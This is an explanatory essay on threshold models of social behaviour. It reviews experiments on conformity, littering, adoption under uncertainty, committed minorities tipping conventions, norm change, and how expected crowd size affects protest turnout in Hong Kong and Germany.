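On Asch's curve, one confederate has almost no effect, three persuade about a third of people, and adding more has no further effect. On the street, a single person staring upwards is enough to make a third of passers-by look up, and each additional person has less effect than the one before. The estimate of c is 107 for Asch and 5 for the street. MacCoun suggests that Asch's participants had a higher threshold because the right answer seemed obvious.

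The step in Asch's results appears between one confederate and three, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily fit so few points. Two simpler models, with one adjustable number each, did better on the measure that penalises flexibility most heavily. But one of them cannot produce a pattern like Asch's, in which the second confederate has more effect than the first.

Jury verdicts also change fairly sharply as more jurors favour conviction, although a verdict is a group outcome rather than an individual's choice. MacCoun fitted his curve to unanimous verdicts by mock juries of twelve. When six jurors favour conviction at the start, the curve gives a 9 percent chance of a guilty verdict, and when nine do, it gives 91 percent. The midpoint is between seven and eight jurors, so those who favour acquittal can prevail even when they start as a minority.

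Some responses do not even rise steadily. In 1990, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues cleared a parking garage of litter, put back between zero and sixteen pieces, and left a handbill on each windscreen. Drivers dropped the handbill less often when there was one piece of litter than when there was none, and more often as the amount increased beyond that. The researchers had predicted this because a single piece draws attention to how clean the rest of the floor is. No at-least rule for littering gives this pattern. MacCoun could match it only by letting c grow with the amount of litter, and he does not count the match as strong evidence for his model.

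### How sharp thresholds can average into a smooth curve

Suppose five people have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each person switches abruptly from staying out to joining, but the share willing to join rises by 20 percentage points with each extra participant. If all five had a threshold of 3, the share would jump from zero to 100 percent at the third participant. The group's curve is the threshold distribution, F, so it is steeper when people's thresholds are more similar.

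The same thing happens when a bundle of fibres carries a growing load, and the model of it has the same structure as Granovetter's. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bundle of identical fibres can collapse all at once, because each fibre that breaks shifts its load onto others that are no stronger. If the fibres differ widely in strength, the damage can build up gradually.

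If everyone who might go along has a perfectly sharp threshold, those thresholds, measured as shares of the people present, would need a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points in Asch's experiment and 34 in the street experiment to produce MacCoun's curve. In simulations, MacCoun confirmed that c tracks how closely people agree on a threshold.

But the passers-by could also all be alike, each becoming gradually more likely to look up as more people stare. MacCoun allows for both explanations, since people may disagree about where the threshold lies, or each may be unsure of it. Each person walks past only once and either looks up or does not, so we cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

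### Why field records can mislead

Thresholds estimated from records of who joined and when are usually too high. Suppose Dana will join a running club once two colleagues have joined, and she checks the sign-up sheet every Monday. One Monday she sees one name, and the next she sees six, so she signs up. A researcher who takes the number of members when she joined as her threshold will record six instead of two.

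The record shows only that her threshold is between two and six. The error is always an overestimate, because a person with an at-least rule never joins below her threshold. It tends to be larger when a club grows quickly. For someone who never joins, the record shows only that the threshold is higher than the largest number that person saw.

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) point out in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* that researchers outside the laboratory observe each person at only one level of adoption, so they cannot identify that person's threshold. They can estimate a population's average threshold, but simulating a cascade requires the shape of the distribution. Another complication is that, in the network model by Wiedermann and colleagues, people with identical rules about their neighbours join at very different levels of overall participation.

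Similarity between friends can also look like influence. Suppose half the people in a town are keen runners. Each keen runner has a 60 percent chance of joining a running club, and everyone else has a 10 percent chance. Nobody influences anybody, but nine out of ten friendships are between people of the same type. If we pick a person and one of their friends at random, the person has a 49 percent chance of being a member if the friend is one, and a 27 percent chance if the friend is not.

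If people with a friend in the running club are nearly twice as likely to join, a researcher could easily mistake this correlation for the friend's influence. Knowing who joined first would not rule out the mistake, because keen runners may join at different times without influencing each other. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing at random what each person learns about the others.

### Asking one person about every group size

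Lazzaro and colleagues avoided both problems by asking each of 399 people what they would do at every possible count. The participants considered seven "products", each represented by an urn of 40 balls. Those who adopted a product drew a ball and received 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while those who declined received 100 points. In some urns, the colours of a quarter, half or all of the balls were hidden.

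For each product, participants said whether they would adopt it if zero, one, two, three or four of four other people did. The researchers later placed each participant with four others and chose a product. They paid the participant according to their answer for the number of those four who had adopted it, so it was in each participant's interest to answer honestly.

An at-least rule fitted 92.9 percent of the answer patterns. Random answers would fit 19 percent of the time, because only six of the 32 possible patterns of five yes-or-no answers never change from yes back to no. This strongly supports the rule, though the method may have contributed to the result. Participants saw the numbers in increasing order, and Lazzaro and colleagues warn that asking about every count may encourage orderly answers.

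People can also fit an at-least rule without being influenced by others, since the rule covers both those who always adopt and those who never do. When 36 of the 40 balls were visibly blue, only 14 percent of participants made their choice depend on the others. When half the balls were hidden and 18 of the 20 visible ones were blue, 58 percent did. Among participants who would adopt at some point, the average threshold rose from 0.30 to 1.59.

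We would expect this if people treat others' choices as evidence, like the phone buyer who collects opinions. But the average threshold was 1.83 for an urn with 20 blue and 20 orange balls, all visible. The others could not know more about that urn than the person deciding, so their choices were no evidence about the chance of winning.

Lazzaro and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some participants may have been nearly indifferent between the gamble and the certain 100 points, so any hint was enough to settle their choice. They may have been unsure how much they would like the gamble and looked to others for guidance, or they may have wanted to conform.

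Large groups of people either always adopt or never do, so the measured thresholds do not form the bell curve that many modellers assume. Every product also has some people with a threshold of zero or one, and they affect how a behaviour spreads through a network. Earlier theorists had argued that when people need several neighbours to adopt a behaviour first, links to distant strangers can stop it from spreading by breaking up the clusters that provide this support.

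Lazzaro and colleagues gave the measured thresholds to simulated people arranged in a ring, each linked to four others, and then replaced some of the local links with distant ones. The distant links helped attractive products spread unless the products' odds were completely hidden. Unattractive products hardly spread with or without distant links. The distant links did no harm in any of the cases. The results might differ for behaviour that is worthwhile only if others join in, which the experiment did not include.

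In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) also found that thresholds vary widely. They estimated thresholds from choices in hypothetical scenarios. The University of Zurich notes in *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026) that these experiments used simplified social signals. The researchers' method also assumes that people follow a threshold rule, whereas Lazzaro and colleagues could see when someone did not.

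### Committed minorities and the 25 percent figure

Researchers can observe a group tipping without knowing its members' thresholds. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested for tipping in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with 194 volunteers in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each suggested a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They could see only their own choices and their partners'.

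Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, and on average 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other members switched in each. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

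The 25 percent is the size of the minority that tips a group, not anyone's personal threshold. In the model that Centola and colleagues use, people choose the name most likely to match their next partner's, judging by their recent partners. When two names carry the same reward, people choose the one that most of the partners they remember used, so each person's threshold is about half.

A quarter can be enough because some people happen to meet many confederates. Suppose only confederates use the new name so far and everyone remembers twelve partners. Twelve is within the range that best fits the experiment. The chance that at least seven of a person's twelve partners used the new name is 1.4 percent if a quarter of the people they meet are confederates, and 0.07 percent if 15 percent are. Anyone who switches makes the new name more common, so the next person is more likely to switch.

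If people remember more partners, chance encounters matter less and it takes a larger minority to tip the group, though still well below half in the model. With the memory length from the experiment, the predicted tipping point in very large groups is 24.3 percent. The model correctly predicted 80 percent of individual choices.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to a name they had just invented, while people may resist giving up a real custom. The experiment also had only five groups on each side of the 25 percent mark. Its results did contradict models in which 10 percent is enough, at least for this kind of game.

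### When a bad norm survives

In the naming game, it made no difference to anyone which name won. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups that would gain from changing. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In every period, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one, at random times, they began to earn more from green.

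When two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty. Each person's penalty grew with the share of the society choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch to green paid the most. Let g be the extra amount a person earns from green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of people choosing green.

If the penalty grows in proportion to the number on the other side, someone who chooses green has a chance of 1 − q of meeting a person who chose blue, and then pays p(1 − q). The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² for green and, by the same reasoning, pq² for blue. The difference is p(1 − 2q), so green is the better choice when g is larger than this, or when

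q > 1/2 − g/(2p).

Andreoni and colleagues call the share on the right the tipping threshold. If the largest penalty is 100 points, the tipping threshold is 43 percent when green is worth an extra 14 points and 30 percent when it is worth an extra 40. People who believe that switching early will speed up the change may switch before this point, and this can start the change. With such people included, the model predicts that societies will switch to green when the tipping threshold is below about 35 percent and otherwise stay with blue.

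| Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|
| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Set by the members (40% on average) | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of these 24 societies. When members could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially after paying heavily for a mismatch. The higher penalty made it harder to leave a norm that had become bad for everyone.

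Andreoni and colleagues also tried other ways to bring about change while keeping the tipping threshold at 43 percent. Five of six societies changed after a poll in which members said which colour they preferred, and four of six did when members were told about preferences in other societies. Showing members everyone's choices immediately worked in only one of six, and people made fewer attempts to start a change, perhaps because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue.

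The payments and tipping threshold were the same in all these societies, so expectations also affected whether people acted. The experiment supports a threshold model in which people weigh rewards, penalties and what they expect others to do. However, the payments created the pressure to conform, so the experiment does not measure how strong that pressure is elsewhere. The people who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

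### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Many models of protest, like Granovetter's model of riots, assume that people follow at-least rules. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy marched every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked university students whether they planned to go and how many other students in the study they thought were planning to go. All three parts of the experiment were completed by 1,234 students.

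The day before the march, about two thirds of the students, chosen at random, learned that 17 percent of those surveyed planned to go. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked everyone whether they had gone.

| Earlier guess about others' plans | Students | Effect on expected turnout | Effect on going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (about 8% on average) | 873 | Rose | Less likely |
| Too high (about 36% on average) | 361 | Fell | More likely |

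The information had opposite effects on the two groups, so averaging over all students could have made its effect look small. The researchers could separate the groups only because they had asked for guesses beforehand.

The students reported their own attendance, though a separate test suggested that they answered sensitive political questions truthfully. News of more marchers made them less likely to go. It should have had the opposite effect if they had taken a high number as a sign that the movement was worth joining, or had tried to please the researchers.

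Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the result. Students may have relied on others to make the march large enough. They may have been deterred by the risk of a violent crackdown, which they believed was more likely at a larger march, even though they also believed a larger march was more likely to succeed. Some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd.

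The students who stayed home when they expected more marchers behaved as if they had an at-most rule. But some of the others may still have had at-least rules. A student who would march only if at least half of the others did would still stay home after learning that 17 percent planned to go instead of 8. The experiment shows that a higher expected turnout discouraged more students than it encouraged over the range in which expectations changed.

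In Germany, the direction of the effect depended on the movement. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021) studied protests by the right-wing party AfD in Berlin and Erfurt and the left-leaning counterprotests against them. The researchers recruited 1,464 supporters of the two sides through Facebook advertisements. Of these, 34 percent were certain they would protest and another 30 percent were undecided. Each supporter saw either a high or a low official turnout forecast for each side.

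A high forecast for their own side reduced right-wing supporters' intention to protest by 0.15 standard deviations and raised left-wing supporters' intention by 0.17. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect. These figures are for intentions, but in Berlin the researchers also asked people to send photos of themselves at the protest, and the photos supported the main result.

Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. The left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, their protests were more enjoyable, and most of society approved of them. A larger crowd can make a street party with music more attractive, even if each person's presence matters less to the political outcome.

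Other researchers have found that protest spreads from person to person. Cantoni and colleagues cite a 2016 study by González, which found that peers' participation made Chilean students more likely to protest. They also cite studies in which social media in Russia and mobile phones in Africa increased turnout. They point out that people in these settings may have learned where, when or why to protest, as well as how many others were going. These studies therefore do not show how knowing the number of participants, by itself, affects people's decisions to protest.

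Cantoni and colleagues do not expect their result to hold everywhere. The Hong Kong march was part of a long movement, under a government that still protected some basic rights. They think at-least rules may be more common when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat.

### Does a person's threshold stay the same?

Lazzaro and colleagues found that some people consistently need more adopters than others do before they adopt a product themselves. In their statistical model, the product's features and a few measured personal traits, such as risk aversion, explain 35 percent of the variation in thresholds. Allowing for other lasting differences between people raises this to 60 percent. But thresholds also depend on the product. People needed 1.43 fewer adopters out of four for an attractive product than for an unattractive one.

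Thresholds can also change when people's opinions do not. In *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024) measured how many others would have to support affirmative action before each person did, among more than 5,000 American adults. Most people's support depended on how many others supported it. After the federal government changed its position, thresholds shifted, although people's beliefs and the benefits they saw in the policy stayed the same.

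Taking part once may also affect whether a person takes part again. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used payments to encourage randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Their thresholds may have fallen, or they may have made friends who went to protests and so seen more people going, with no change in their thresholds.

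The best evidence for at-least rules comes from experiments in which each person chooses privately for every possible number of others taking part. Most people in these experiments follow such a rule. As that number rises, the share of a group that joins can jump at one point or increase gradually, depending on how much its members' thresholds differ. Thresholds are partly personal, but they also change with the situation, so a threshold measured for one choice may not predict another. A larger expected crowd can draw some people to a protest and keep others at home.
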